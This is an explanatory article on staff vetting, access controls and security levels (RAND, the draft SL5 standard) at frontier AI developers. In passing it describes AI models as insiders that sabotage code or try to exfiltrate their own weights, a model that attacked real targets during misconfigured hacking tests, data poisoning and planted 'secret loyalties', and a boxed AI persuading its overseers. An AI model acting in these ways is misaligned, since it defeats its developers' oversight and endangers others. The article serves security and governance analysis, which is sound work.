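# Access controls and vetting of staff for developing and testing powerful AI systems

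## What is being protected, and from whom

Access controls and staff vetting are how an organisation decides whom to trust with something valuable or dangerous, and limits what those people can do with it. Governments have long applied them to nuclear weapons and to laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. Researchers, security specialists and lawmakers now ask how far the companies that develop powerful AI systems need them too, especially for newly trained systems. The best known of these companies are Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Their main products are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to answer questions and write software. These models increasingly work as "agents", running commands and changing files on a computer with little supervision.

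### What staff can reach

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other machines without the developer's knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by a large group of experts, points out that a thief would face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressures that push companies to be careful. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, add that new owners could train away the safety measures and use the model to speed up their own AI research. As of December 2025, there was no publicly confirmed case of such a theft.

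Model weights are harder to steal unnoticed than research secrets because they run to several terabytes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems, so a large copy takes longer and is easier to notice. A better training method, however, may fit in a page of notes or in the memory of someone about to change jobs. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that one compromised insider could take years of research in minutes.

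Staff with access to training code and training data could also sabotage a model. Delaney and colleagues describe how a hostile employee could poison the next model's training data or corrupt the programs that grade its answers during training. The damage could build up from one model to the next and be hard to detect. *AI Integrity* (2026) ranks such attacks by difficulty. Making a model less reliable is among the easiest, and training it to have a "secret loyalty", a hidden disposition to serve one person or state, is among the hardest. The same work counts company executives among those who might try to instil a secret loyalty, because a sudden leap in a model's abilities would be an unusual temptation. Executives usually decide who else gets access, so vetting only the people below them leaves this risk unaddressed.

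Companies also have models that they never intend the public to use. Developers train their released models to refuse dangerous requests, and add filters to catch some of what the training misses. An unsafeguarded version, which developers often call "helpful-only", is a copy without that training or those filters, used internally for testing. It is useful because a tester who wants to know whether a model could help someone make a pathogen learns very little from a refusal. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on security inside AI companies, lists some riskier copies: those given extra training, for example on biological data, to find the limit of what the model can do, and those that researchers have trained to misbehave in order to study misbehaviour.

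An employee who can log in to one of these models can ask it questions and take away the answers without having to steal anything. This kind of access sometimes reaches people the company did not intend to have it. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that in 2026 contractors at data-labelling firms got into Anthropic models outside their assigned work. One of those models was running without its blocking biological filters.

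The last thing to protect is the computers on which tests run, where harm can occur without anyone intending it. To measure how well a model can break into computers, testers switch off its safeguards against hacking and let it try. If someone has misconfigured the test environment, the model may reach the internet and attack real targets. This happened in three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 and discussed again in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

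### Why a newly trained model is a special case

Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, often before any public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) starts from the expectation that companies will first use their most advanced systems internally. Companies already do this. According to Delaney and colleagues, OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it in 2023. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview, a model with a strong ability to find and exploit software flaws, for six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026.

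In those weeks, the model differs from most public products in three ways. First, nobody has measured its abilities properly, so a rule that ties access to danger has to rely on a guess based on earlier models and on scores taken during training. Second, safeguards may be missing or partial. Anthropic's *Risk Report* says that the company's monitoring for misuse such as bioweapons work covers much but not all of its internal traffic. Third, outsiders don't know that the model exists, so they can't test it or object to its use.

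Some models remain internal. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, reported on an internal model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos and that Anthropic does not plan to release. Such a model does not get the outside testing that comes with a launch. *Closing the AI Security Gap* adds that some internal versions may not be evaluated at all, since a small copy for a research team may never trigger the company's own procedure. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) objects that policymakers and the public lack the information to judge any of this.

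Delaney and colleagues doubt that an internal model is easier for an outside hacker to steal than a public one, and think it may be harder. They also measure the danger of internal use against what public models already allow. By that standard, a new model that is only slightly better than the one on sale and has the same safeguards adds little risk, even if it is kept secret. A model adds more risk if it is much more capable than its predecessor or lacks the public version's safeguards.

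### The insider

An insider is someone an organisation trusts with access who could use it to cause harm, whether deliberately, under pressure or through carelessness. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) uses the word more narrowly, for someone who betrays that trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. The wider sense suits this subject better, because a company has to grant access before it knows who will betray its trust.

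Some insiders cause harm intentionally, because they have a grievance, a cause or a plan to sell what they take. Others are coerced or recruited by outsiders. A foreign intelligence service may pay an employee, threaten her family or deceive her about whom she is helping. Martin and Mercer judge that insiders directed by a capable outside actor can do the most harm, which is plausible, since they combine an employee's access with the outside actor's resources. Insiders can also cause harm through carelessness, without anyone intending it, as when a tired engineer approves a request without reading it or leaves a test machine connected to the internet.

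Martin and Mercer observe that most known insiders turned after they joined, and that fewer applied for the job already intending harm. A check at hiring, however thorough, therefore comes too early for most of the people it is meant to find. They also observe that skilled insiders hide, and that organisations tend to mistake a lack of known cases for a lack of cases.

AI models can themselves behave like insiders, and Martin and Mercer treat them this way, as do Delaney and colleagues. A model with access to a company's code could in principle sabotage that code or try to copy its own weights to another machine. Vetting people doesn't prevent this, but the risk is another reason to be careful about who starts a new model and where.

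### The basic controls

Personnel vetting means checking a person's identity, history, finances, contacts and conduct before the organisation gives them access. Continuous vetting keeps up these checks for as long as the person has it, and is the obvious way to guard against insiders who become a threat only after getting access.

Need-to-know is the rule that people see only what their task requires. Compartmentation applies this rule to a whole project, dividing it so that no ordinary team sees all of it. The two-person rule requires two authorised people to take part in a sensitive action. Logging records who did what, so that colleagues or software can search for odd behaviour. Finally, a developer can require a review committee, inside or outside the company, to assess or approve a test, an internal deployment or a release.

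Delaney and colleagues sort the evidence about insiders by means, motive and opportunity, which helps show what each control is for. Vetting addresses motive, while need-to-know, the two-person rule and logging reduce opportunity. None of these controls reduces means, and a powerful model adds to the means of everyone who can use it. The committee, unlike the other controls, guards against bad decisions by honest people.

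Companies already have some of this in place. At Anthropic, a second employee must approve a request for access to model weights, and a central system collects logs and looks for anomalies. But the company says its protections do not extend to threats from "sophisticated insiders". Its definition covers insiders who have lasting access to systems that process model weights or who can request temporary access, and does not require unusual skill. As of February 2026, then, the threats outside the scope of its protections included people who handle the weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* places the leading companies at about the third of five security levels on a scale by RAND, an American research organisation. That level is supposed to stop insider threats, which is more than Anthropic claims for its own protections.

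### One model's path from training to wide internal use

Suppose a company is about to finish training a model called Heron. Heron is invented, but its path broadly follows the one Anthropic described in the Claude Mythos Preview system card, which reports that model's tests and their results.

In its last weeks of training, Heron is stored on a computer cluster where fifty engineers have accounts. The company saves snapshots of the model during training, so many versions of increasing ability already exist, including one without safeguards. Someone chose the fifty engineers, perhaps a year ago and for a weaker model. The number of people who actually have access is probably higher. Martin and Mercer describe "privilege creep", in which people move to a new role and keep their old access.

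After training ends, an engineer asks for permission to load the weights onto test machines, and a colleague approves the request. This two-person rule covers access to the weights. The company must decide separately whether the engineer also needs a second person for what she does next, such as copying the weights somewhere else.

The decision made with the least information is whether to run the early test, and under what conditions. An early test is the first trial of a newly trained model, before its abilities are known and before wider internal use. The conditions include which machines to use, whether they connect to the internet, and what the model may do on them. With models before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let staff start using a snapshot once evaluations during training suggested that it was ready. For Mythos Preview, it added a 24-hour period in which only a small testing group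 could use the model, and the model was kept out of tools that would let it act on internal systems.

Heron's developer does the same and picks twenty people. Anthropic's testers came from security, alignment research (which studies whether a model does what its developers intend) and interpretability research (which examines a model's inner workings). They ran about a dozen checks in parallel. They replayed a week of real coding requests from staff to see how the model would handle them, and security specialists pressed it to steal its own weights, which it refused to do. Meanwhile, a biologist on Heron's team asks for the version without safeguards. That version is more dangerous and requires a new grant of access, and the biologist may well be a contractor whom the company has never vetted.

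On Tuesday the testers combined their findings into a single recommendation. At Anthropic, research leadership reviewed it before lifting the block, and the first early version of Mythos Preview went into internal use on 24 February 2026. For Heron, too, someone must have the power to say no, and it matters a good deal whether that person is also responsible for the launch date.

The company says yes, and two thousand employees get Heron the same afternoon, a hundredfold increase in one day. The model also gains access to the company's code and perhaps to the systems that will train its successor. The company now has to decide whether the two thousand include contractors, who reads the logs, and what finding would be bad enough to withdraw the model.

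Anthropic's experience at this last stage suggests that tighter access is not always safer. The day of testing found no sign of consistent hostile goals, but it missed the most concerning behaviours, which came to light only in later, monitored use by staff. This was partly because the test was short and partly because a small group could not give the model work as varied as the whole company later did. Restricting access to a new model reduces the number of people who could misuse it, but also the number who might discover what is wrong with it. Anthropic still thought the restricted test was worthwhile and said it would repeat it.

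At each of these points a company could add or tighten a control. Whether it should depends on how well the controls prevent harm and what drawbacks they have. Martin, a former head of the British government's agency for protective security, and Mercer concede that many established practices in their field rest on limited evidence. No theft of weights has been confirmed, but this doesn't show that the controls work, because the same would be true if nobody had tried or if nobody had noticed. Controls can also delay work by days, drive away staff who would rather work somewhere less guarded, and leave faults unfound because too few people were allowed to look.

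## The proposals and the reasoning behind them

Philosophers and AI safety researchers were the first to argue for strict control over the people who handle powerful AI, and they did so before anyone had built it. Later writers could study real AI companies, and most of them took their proposed measures from nuclear weapons programmes.

### Confining the machine and closing the project

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied an "Oracle AI", a system that does nothing except answer questions. They saw no strong reason to think that machine intelligence would stop at the human level, and they worried that a system well beyond it would have great power to steer the future towards flawed goals. They found that even locking such a system up and only asking it questions presents considerable challenges, although this sounds much easier than making it safe in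 general.

If a system can act only through its answers, the person who reads them is its only route to the outside world. Locked doors and disconnected cables don't stop that person from believing the system and carrying out its plan. Vetting doesn't help much either, because background checks look for things like debt, deceit and divided loyalties, and an honest, loyal employee can still be persuaded by a good argument. Having a second person in the room helps more, though the system could persuade both of them.

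A developer can accept limiting a model to answering questions, as an "oracle", for a day or two. Anthropic did something close to this in its 24-hour test of Claude Mythos Preview. Few developers want an oracle as a product, because they sell agents and a model that could only answer questions would lose much of its value.

In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit research group, replied to an AI researcher who had asked what a good project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would need. AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. The institute published the reply five years later as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022). It covers the whole organisation around the machine, not just the machine's confinement, and grades projects on six qualities. The scale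 runs from a token effort to adequate, and higher for some qualities. Three of the qualities concern staff and access: trustworthy command, closed research and operational security.

He expected the first successful project to spend at least a year with an AGI that it could not yet use safely. During that year, anyone with the code could remove the safety measures, run the system at full strength and, in his view, destroy the world. He also guessed that leaked ideas would let a rival build an unsafe version with about a tenth of the labour. If he is right, a single leak would undo everything else the project does well, which would justify almost any inconvenience to staff.

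Adequate operational security requires every member of the project to go through screening like that for a government security clearance. The code runs in a server room with no outside connection and cleared guards inside, so even a major government would need an unusual effort to steal it quietly. Adequate closure requires everyone on the project to agree with keeping its research secret, and information that not everyone needs is shared only with those who need it. Yudkowsky adds that merging a screened team with an unscreened one doesn't average their standards, because unscreened people are now in the building. The same reasoning applies to a developer that vets its employees and then hires contractors it hasn't vetted.

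Trustworthy command covers executives, whom vetting usually leaves out. Yudkowsky wants everyone in charge, including the board, to understand how dangerous the system is. He even says that the board should not object if technical leaders keep a means of erasing the disks in case the board suddenly decides to publish the AI. This would restrain a reckless board, but it would also give a few engineers the kind of power to act alone that the two-person rule exists to remove, so the scheme depends heavily on who those engineers are.

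Readers of the forum LessWrong, where the text appeared, raised some good objections. One wrote that secrecy breeds groupthink, and that each additional person who understands a project might stop it from doing something stupid. Another pointed out that researchers can quit and start a rival company with what they have learned, which neither screening nor guards will prevent. A third said that clearances mainly filter out likely spies, thrill-seekers and rule-breakers, and don't show whether someone can keep a secret. He suggested testing that directly by offering an employee in one section a bonus for getting restricted information from another section, and seeing whether anyone reports him. Yudkowsky himself had doubts about the top grade, military-grade security, because he didn't trust the sort of organization that could supply it.

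The case for these controls depends mainly on the premise about leaks, which holds only if there is a wide gap between the secret system and what everyone else already has. Delaney and colleagues' comparison of internal models with public ones applies here too. Yudkowsky's controls make sense for a developer that is far ahead of the public, but for one that is a few months ahead, the argument has to rest on smaller harms, and the drawbacks of the controls matter more.

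### Treating developers as weapons laboratories

By 2024 the argument was about actual companies rather than imagined projects. That June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published a book-length manuscript called *Situational Awareness*. Its chapter on security, *Lock Down the Labs*, criticised AI companies for comparing their security with that of "random tech startups" rather than national defence projects. Aschenbrenner thought that companies might build AGI as early as 2027, and that AI beyond the human level would decide military competition between states. He therefore expected foreign intelligence services to try as hard as they could to steal it. In his judgement, the companies could barely keep out amateur hackers, let alone China's Ministry of State Security.

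Aschenbrenner argued that AI companies were already working out the methods on which later models would depend. He was answering an objection he expected, that the theft of an old model's weights, such as GPT-4's, would matter little. A developer can set up security for a future model's weights before that model exists, but its current staff already know the methods. If those methods are worth protecting, vetting has to start before there is a dangerous model.

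Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the forecast of imminent AGI rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. The objection is fair, but it affects how urgent the controls are more than whether a developer needs them, because a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview is worth stealing whether or not it counts as AGI.

The reply *Against Aschenbrenner* makes a more basic objection, that his account helps to create the dangerous world it claims to describe. The essay draws on the scholar Nathan Sears, who argued that twentieth-century governments failed to deal properly with threats to humanity because they treated them as matters of national security. On this view, a developer that clears its staff and closes its research in the name of beating China encourages China to do the same, and both then have a reason to hurry. The objection is hard to test,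 and it doesn't show that the controls fail to stop thieves, but it is a reason to care how governments justify them. A rule that stops a contractor from opening an unsafeguarded version can be justified without citing a foreign enemy.

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, has written books on the harms of government secrecy but argues for much more of it in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025). He draws on an April 2025 report by Gladstone AI, an American firm with ties to the federal government. By his account, Gladstone found that an attack costing less than $20,000 could paralyse a data centre, and that parts made in China could give attackers a way in. It also described how hackers could work out the design of a small AI model from the power its hardware consumes.

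These weaknesses are serious, but none depends on a disloyal employee, and vetting would not fix them. The finding relevant to staff is that Chinese intelligence services, which use human agents as well as electronic surveillance, probably already have access to important secrets, including model weights. That is uncertain, and no one had publicly confirmed a theft of weights by the end of 2025, eight months after the report. Gladstone's evidence, as Arnold relays it, makes a strong case for better buildings and hardware and a weaker one for background checks.

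Arnold's scheme sorts models by risk. Low-risk models would face only minimal disclosure requirements. Developers of intermediate models would have to publish information and run safety evaluations, and the state would enforce secrecy for sensitive assets such as weights and new methods. High-risk models would need government-audited data centres, and the government would treat the models and the methods for building them as state secrets. Staff would need federal vetting and clearance, followed by continuous training in security and in recognising insider threats. Arnold also backed the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a bill that would have the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, write a security playbook for advanced AI.

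Arnold's opponents think that companies already have strong reasons to protect themselves, and that regulation would slow them down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed compulsory disclosure as a middle course. Arnold answers that disclosure doesn't keep anyone out, and that a private company can't be expected to hold off a determined foreign state by itself. Publishing a safety plan surely doesn't stop a spy, but Arnold offers no evidence on whether a security clearance would.

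Arnold's proposal also has a timing problem. It would sort models into tiers by traits such as autonomous decision-making, strategic planning and whether a model holds on to its goals under pressure. Nobody can measure those traits properly while a model is still in training, but the engineers who train it need their clearances before they start. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) says a standard government background check takes months or even years, so officials would have to guess a model's tier long before anyone had tested it. If they guessed too low, uncleared people would build a high-risk model and know how they had done it. A whole team could also wait a year for clearance to build an ordinary model because officials had set its tier too high.

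### A single national project

Some American officials would go beyond regulating the companies. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a project to build AGI on the scale of the Manhattan Project. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance to ask what would reduce the dangers if the American government took direct control of AGI development. She takes no position on whether this is likely or wise.

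Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven features, and staff vetting is not one of them. She mentions clearances only in passing, when she notes that a side project on verifying treaties could manage with less strict ones. Presumably a secret government project would run background checks anyway. The other proposals mostly try to protect a project from its employees, but she is more interested in how employees could protect everyone else if a dangerous decision came from above.

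Her boldest proposal would let any member of the technical staff, however junior, halt a training run by going to one designated person, whose job is to carry out the order. Senior staff would take turns in this post and keep away from the model while they held it, in case the model had learned to manipulate people. This is a practical answer to the Oracle problem. Whoever called the halt might have to justify it in writing within the hour. If the threat looked credible, it would go to the project's board and a senior government official within several more hours, and the board would make the final decision. She compares this with Toyota's factories, where anyone on the line can pull a cord to stop production.

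An insider could abuse the power to pause work by sabotaging the project and claiming to be cautious. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges this and describes a weaker version in which staff may only request a pause. The choice between the two depends on how fast things could go wrong. Some researchers think it possible that an AI system could improve itself beyond human control within hours or minutes, in which case a request would come too late. The risk of sabotage seems tolerable, since a pause of more than an hour would need senior approval, and a saboteur acting alone could waste only an hour at a time and would have to give his name and reasons each time.

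For less urgent concerns, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent channel modelled on one at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A panel of three people, ideally with technical knowledge and from outside the employee's chain of command, would hear the complaint and try to settle it. Contractors could use the channel too, and anyone who lost could appeal. Employees could stay anonymous by having someone else speak for them. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks this could be very useful, because agencies have sometimes punished people for using such channels, even where their own rules forbid it. She would also widen the law that protects whistleblowers, which now covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger", a standard few people could prove an AI system meets when experts dispute its risks.

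Urgent news would need a faster route. Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, a system American agencies have used since 1959 to send warnings to the White House. In its first year, it cut the delivery time for critical messages from nine and a half hours to less than one. In her version, staff would report at regular intervals, each time the computing power behind a model grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list drawn up in advance.

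Decisions on testing and use would go to the board, which would act as a review committee with legal force. Its approval, by more than a simple majority, would be necessary at four points:

- before the main training run begins
- after that run, and before the further training that adds skills and safeguards
- before internal deployment
- whenever the model is to get access to more systems, data or computing power

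None of these exactly covers the early test. The board needs test results before it can sensibly approve internal deployment, so someone has to run the new model first, and the list doesn't specify who can authorize that. Hastings-Woodhouse would let the board approve internal use for some purposes and not others, so the board could approve the model for testing alone.

At each point the technical staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe in a particular setting. In nuclear power this can be quite exact. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects a reactor's designers to show that a large meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. AI has nothing comparable, and Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models well beyond today's. A board that applied her standard strictly would therefore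 stop the project, perhaps for years, and she openly accepts this. A government that had set up the project to beat China seems very unlikely to accept it as calmly, and Congress could take away the powers it had given the board.

A single national project would make these controls easier to apply in some respects. Its leaders could set one threshold for pausing without worrying that a less careful company would overtake them. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that, when she wrote, Anthropic's policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious rival was pulling ahead. A government project could also have an inspector general, an official with power to demand records and hear from whistleblowers. And if the government used emergency economic powers to stop large training runs elsewhere, staff who disliked the rules would have no American competitor to join. She thinks the government might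 be able to use its powers this way, although lawyers disagree.

However, a race between states would replace the race between companies. Several Manhattan Project scientists later thought that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made them reckless. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants the people who assess China's progress to work separately from the people who build the AI. Independent board members would also be harder to find, since the project may have hired many of the qualified people. She would recruit from outside testing groups such as METR, which measures what AI models can do, but those recruits would need security clearances.

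Yudkowsky had already considered a single worldwide project, under the heading "Unrealistic". He told readers not to attempt it because in practice they would only create a more dangerous competitor under leaders he didn't trust. Hastings-Woodhouse largely leaves the danger of concentrated power out of her paper, though she recommends planning for a coup from within.

### Making the research itself secret

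Another approach would be for government agencies to classify AI research, including research done outside government, as they do nuclear research under the Atomic Energy Act. Anyone who published it would face the same penalties as for publishing other classified material. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines whether this would survive in court, but doesn't argue that it should come first among AI policies. Classification would have a large effect on staff at both companies and universities, because people who work with classified information in the United States need a clearance, which requires federal vetting.

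The argument for secrecy has a good historical example. Around 1940, before any government required it, physicists led by Leo Szilard withheld results that might have helped Nazi Germany. One unpublished paper reported that graphite would work very well for slowing neutrons in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, but they never obtained enough of it for key experiments. Keeping one measurement secret may therefore have made a real difference, although the basic science of the bomb was already public.

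Mark and Scher suggest that the secrecy that followed may have indirectly succeeded, since there are no widely publicised reports of a non-state group having a nuclear weapon. This is weak evidence, because bomb material is also extremely hard to make, and even a group with a perfect design would have needed some.

The main legal obstacle to a ban on publishing research is the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. Such a ban would be a classic prior restraint, in which the government forbids speech before it happens. Courts presume prior restraints unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. The government would struggle to meet that standard with a forecast that a training method might contribute to a dangerous model some years from now. Congress would also have to pass a new law, because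 existing laws don't give any agency the authority to impose such a ban.

Mark and Scher conclude, partly from the case of Daniel Bernstein and later rulings, that the constitution probably protects a model's algorithms but probably doesn't protect its weights. Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program in the 1990s without a government licence. As they read the decisions, courts treated the program as speech when it communicated ideas to other people, but not when it only instructed a machine. The case is not binding, because it never reached the Supreme Court. Their conclusion is a problem for anyone who wants to stop leaks, because the government would have more power over the weights, which are already easier to guard, than over methods that an engineer can remember.

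The First Amendment restrains the government, not private employers, so a company can make its researchers sign confidentiality agreements and dismiss those who break them. Classification would mainly add criminal penalties and cover people who have signed no agreement, and the constitutional objection is strongest for those people.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Nearly all of these proposals borrow something from nuclear weapons, so it matters whether AI is similar enough to them. The most important difference is that stealing plutonium reduces the stock, which someone can detect by weighing it, whereas copying model weights leaves the originals in place. AI Frontiers describes copying as trivial for anyone with unthrottled access to the files.

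Where a developer has limits and logs like Anthropic's, a large copy leaves a trace, but the trace helps only if someone reads the logs in time. If they miss the theft, no later stocktaking will reveal it, and nobody can get the weights back, because the thief may have made more copies. Controls that act before or during the copying, such as the two-person rule, therefore matter even more for weights than for plutonium.

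Someone who steals a warhead design still has to produce the fissile material, a second barrier that AI mostly lacks. Mark and Scher compare computer chips to fissile material and better algorithms to nuclear science. The comparison works fairly well for training a new model, which takes enormous numbers of chips, but badly for a stolen model, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips and the thief can buy or rent them.

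AI companies also want thousands of employees to use their models every day, whereas no army lets thousands of people handle its warheads daily. At its peak the Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people, and according to AI Frontiers the FBI ran background checks on all of them. Scientists at Los Alamos, its secret laboratory in New Mexico, lived on site and could not discuss their work with their families. The proposals would be hopeless if protecting AI required such measures. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told the magazine that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would leave to work for a startup.

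Sella Nevo, who led RAND's report on protecting model weights, thinks this misreads what he and his colleagues recommend. Even SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, would apply its strictest rules only to small groups who work directly on the most advanced models. Most work at AI companies, he says, doesn't require the ability to read the weights. An employee who types questions into a model has no more access to its weights than a customer. A developer like the one that built Heron could therefore keep the heaviest vetting for its fifty engineers with accounts on the training cluster and leave the other two thousand employees under ordinary checks and logging. But dividing staff this way leaves out the biologist who uses the version without safeguards. She doesn't work with the weights, but she could do harm with the model's answers alone, so she should get the heaviest vetting too.

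Private ownership causes different problems. Companies can't run federal background checks themselves, and by some counts nearly half of top AI researchers come from China, which would make many of them difficult or impossible to clear. Companies also have to sell what they build, and Nevo knows of no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet while ensuring that nobody can extract its secrets. Outsiders have recovered parts of one OpenAI model by sending it queries. They can also train a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers, a technique called distillation. A weapons laboratory doesn't have to sell its product, so its kind of secrecy suits an AI model best in the weeks before release, when only insiders have access. In the talk *Security*, a leader of the SL5 Task Force, a group of about forty people from across the industry, explained that it hopes to give American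 developers the option of the highest level of security within three years.

The comparison with weapons laboratories applies more to people than to material. A foreign service that wants the weights can recruit at any level of a company, just as it could at a weapons laboratory, and in both places a few people could do irreversible damage. An intelligence agency may be the closest precedent for guarding the weights, because its secrets are also easy to copy. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who had passed the kind of clearance that Yudkowsky and Arnold recommend, took a large number of classified documents from the NSA. Afterwards the agency required two authorised people to approve decisions on sensitive data, watched its staff for unusual behaviour and ran independent audits. Anne Neuberger, then its chief risk officer, told AI Frontiers that the agency had to recognise the threat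 from insiders it trusted.

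## The RAND security levels and the draft SL5 standard

The most detailed published scheme for AI developers consists of five security levels from RAND and a draft standard for the highest, SL5. The draft specifies details that broader proposals leave open, such as who may enter a room alone and how often a company must re-vet employees.

### Five levels for five kinds of attack

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) introduced the scale. Nevo and his colleagues focused on theft of the weights because a thief who has them avoids almost all the cost of developing the model. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. RAND estimates that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per 750 words or so. The thief would also need the model's architecture, the plan of how its parts fit together, but might be able to work that out from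 the weights.

Each level describes how strong an attack a developer's security should withstand. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) later extended the scale to research secrets such as better training methods. The staff measures in this table come from that paper, and a company would add them to the measures that protect its weights.

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Main staff measures for research secrets |
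|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | None beyond those for the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Need-to-know sharing, security training, exit procedures for leavers, protection for whistleblowers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Screening of new hires, spot checks, software that looks for odd behaviour, formal compartments |
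| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed hackers and intelligence agencies | Two-person access to the most sensitive secrets, travel rules, reporting of relationships, compulsory holidays |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Stricter compartments again, and vetting to a government standard, which may start at SL4 |

Compulsory holidays are meant to expose irregularities while the person who usually hides them is away.

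SL3 protects against fewer insider threats than the word "insider" in RAND's definition suggests. It covers an employee with a grudge who acts alone, but if a foreign intelligence agency recruits the same employee, she becomes part of an SL4 or SL5 operation. Her employer can't tell the difference when it hires her, and may not be able to later. So even if the leading companies are at about SL3, as *Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates, they have little protection against an employee who works for a foreign state.

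RAND is also less confident about SL5, the top level. It defines the first four levels as systems that can "likely" stop the attacks in question, but says only that an SL5 system could plausibly stop most of them.

RAND urged companies to take some steps right away, including reducing the number of people who can reach the weights and setting up programmes to detect insider threats. Nevo pointed out that most staff don't need to read the weights, and from SL3 upwards RAND wants them to work through interfaces that resist copying. An engineer can then send a request to the machine that holds the weights and get a result back without being able to take the file.

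Research methods are also valuable, and they are harder to guard. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Stealing a year's worth of methods would therefore help a thief nearly as much as tripling his computing power.

The scale rests mostly on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff from leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security, but only two experts on insider threats. The researchers looked for a real case of each type of attack and included a few attacks that experts thought likely or had seen in secret work, so the list of attacks is fairly solid. But the ratings of how easily each kind of attacker could carry them out are rough averages of the experts' opinions, and most experts commented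 on only a minority of the attacks. Interviews also can't establish whether a given set of measures would stop a given attacker.

### From a scale to a standard

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, turned the top level into a set of rules. They lead the SL5 Task Force, which began in March 2025 within the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. Its technical group has grown to about a hundred people. According to MATS, a research training programme, Thiergart now runs the project as a security lab that is building mock SL5 data centres with AI developers.

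The draft SL5 standard is at version 0.1, from March 2026, and the task force expects to revise it considerably. It mainly covers measures that take years to prepare, and it builds on a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency. The goal is that by 2028 or 2029 a developer could implement SL5 within six months of deciding to.

Thiergart and colleagues plan for an attacker with the equivalent of a thousand experts who are years ahead of public knowledge, and up to a billion dollars to spend over several years. They mainly have in mind a developer that has almost automated its own AI research. At that point, a model would be worth more for the research it does inside the company than for what customers pay to use it, so the company could afford to cut it off from the internet. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *The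 Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that, on the present path, companies will probably automate their research before anyone achieves SL5.

SL5 protection applies to "covered models", which are models that pass ability thresholds chosen by the company. This leaves a gap during early testing, when nobody has yet measured what a newly trained model can do. RAND had already suggested in 2024 that a company could apply the protections by default to any potentially risky model until someone has assessed it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* similarly proposes that companies jointly commit to stronger default security for any internal model that adds risk beyond their best public one.

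Under a default rule, the invented model Heron would have full protection from its first dangerous-looking snapshot, and its developer could relax the rules after seeing the test results. That order seems better because the developer can loosen the rules in an afternoon if they prove too strict, but cannot undo the theft of a file.

The draft's staff rules depend on the physical layout it requires. All work on covered models takes place on a closed network with no connection to the outside. Parts of that network, called Weight Enclaves, hold the weights. Each enclave is in a single building, runs only code that the company has tested and signed, and has a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Every computer on the closed network, even one in a San Francisco office, has to be in a "Red Zone", a shielded room, normally without windows, built to the standards that American intelligence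 agencies use for secret material.

### Five levels of staff

Under the draft, the company gives every position a sensitivity level, from SenL-1 to SenL-5, and reviews it once a year. The level depends on the position's access to covered models and to the systems that protect them. The eCFR's *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements* sets out three levels for the American government's national security posts, based on how much damage the holder could do. The two approaches usually agree, but they may not for executives. A chief executive who never logs in to an enclave could get a low level under the draft, even though he can order other people to copy the weights.

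Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", which is similar to the SF-86 form on which applicants for a US security clearance disclose their background. But the company can check the answers only against sources that private employers can lawfully access.

| Level | Checks | What the employee agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1, ordinary company access | Disclosure form, new screening every 18 months | A confidentiality agreement and monitoring |
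| SenL-2 | Disclosure form | As for SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form | Also to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the employee and referees | Also to give notice of travel and follow the dual authorisation rules |
| SenL-5, custodians of the weights | As for SenL-4, with new screening every 13 months | Also to follow special rules for custodians and accept restrictions after leaving |

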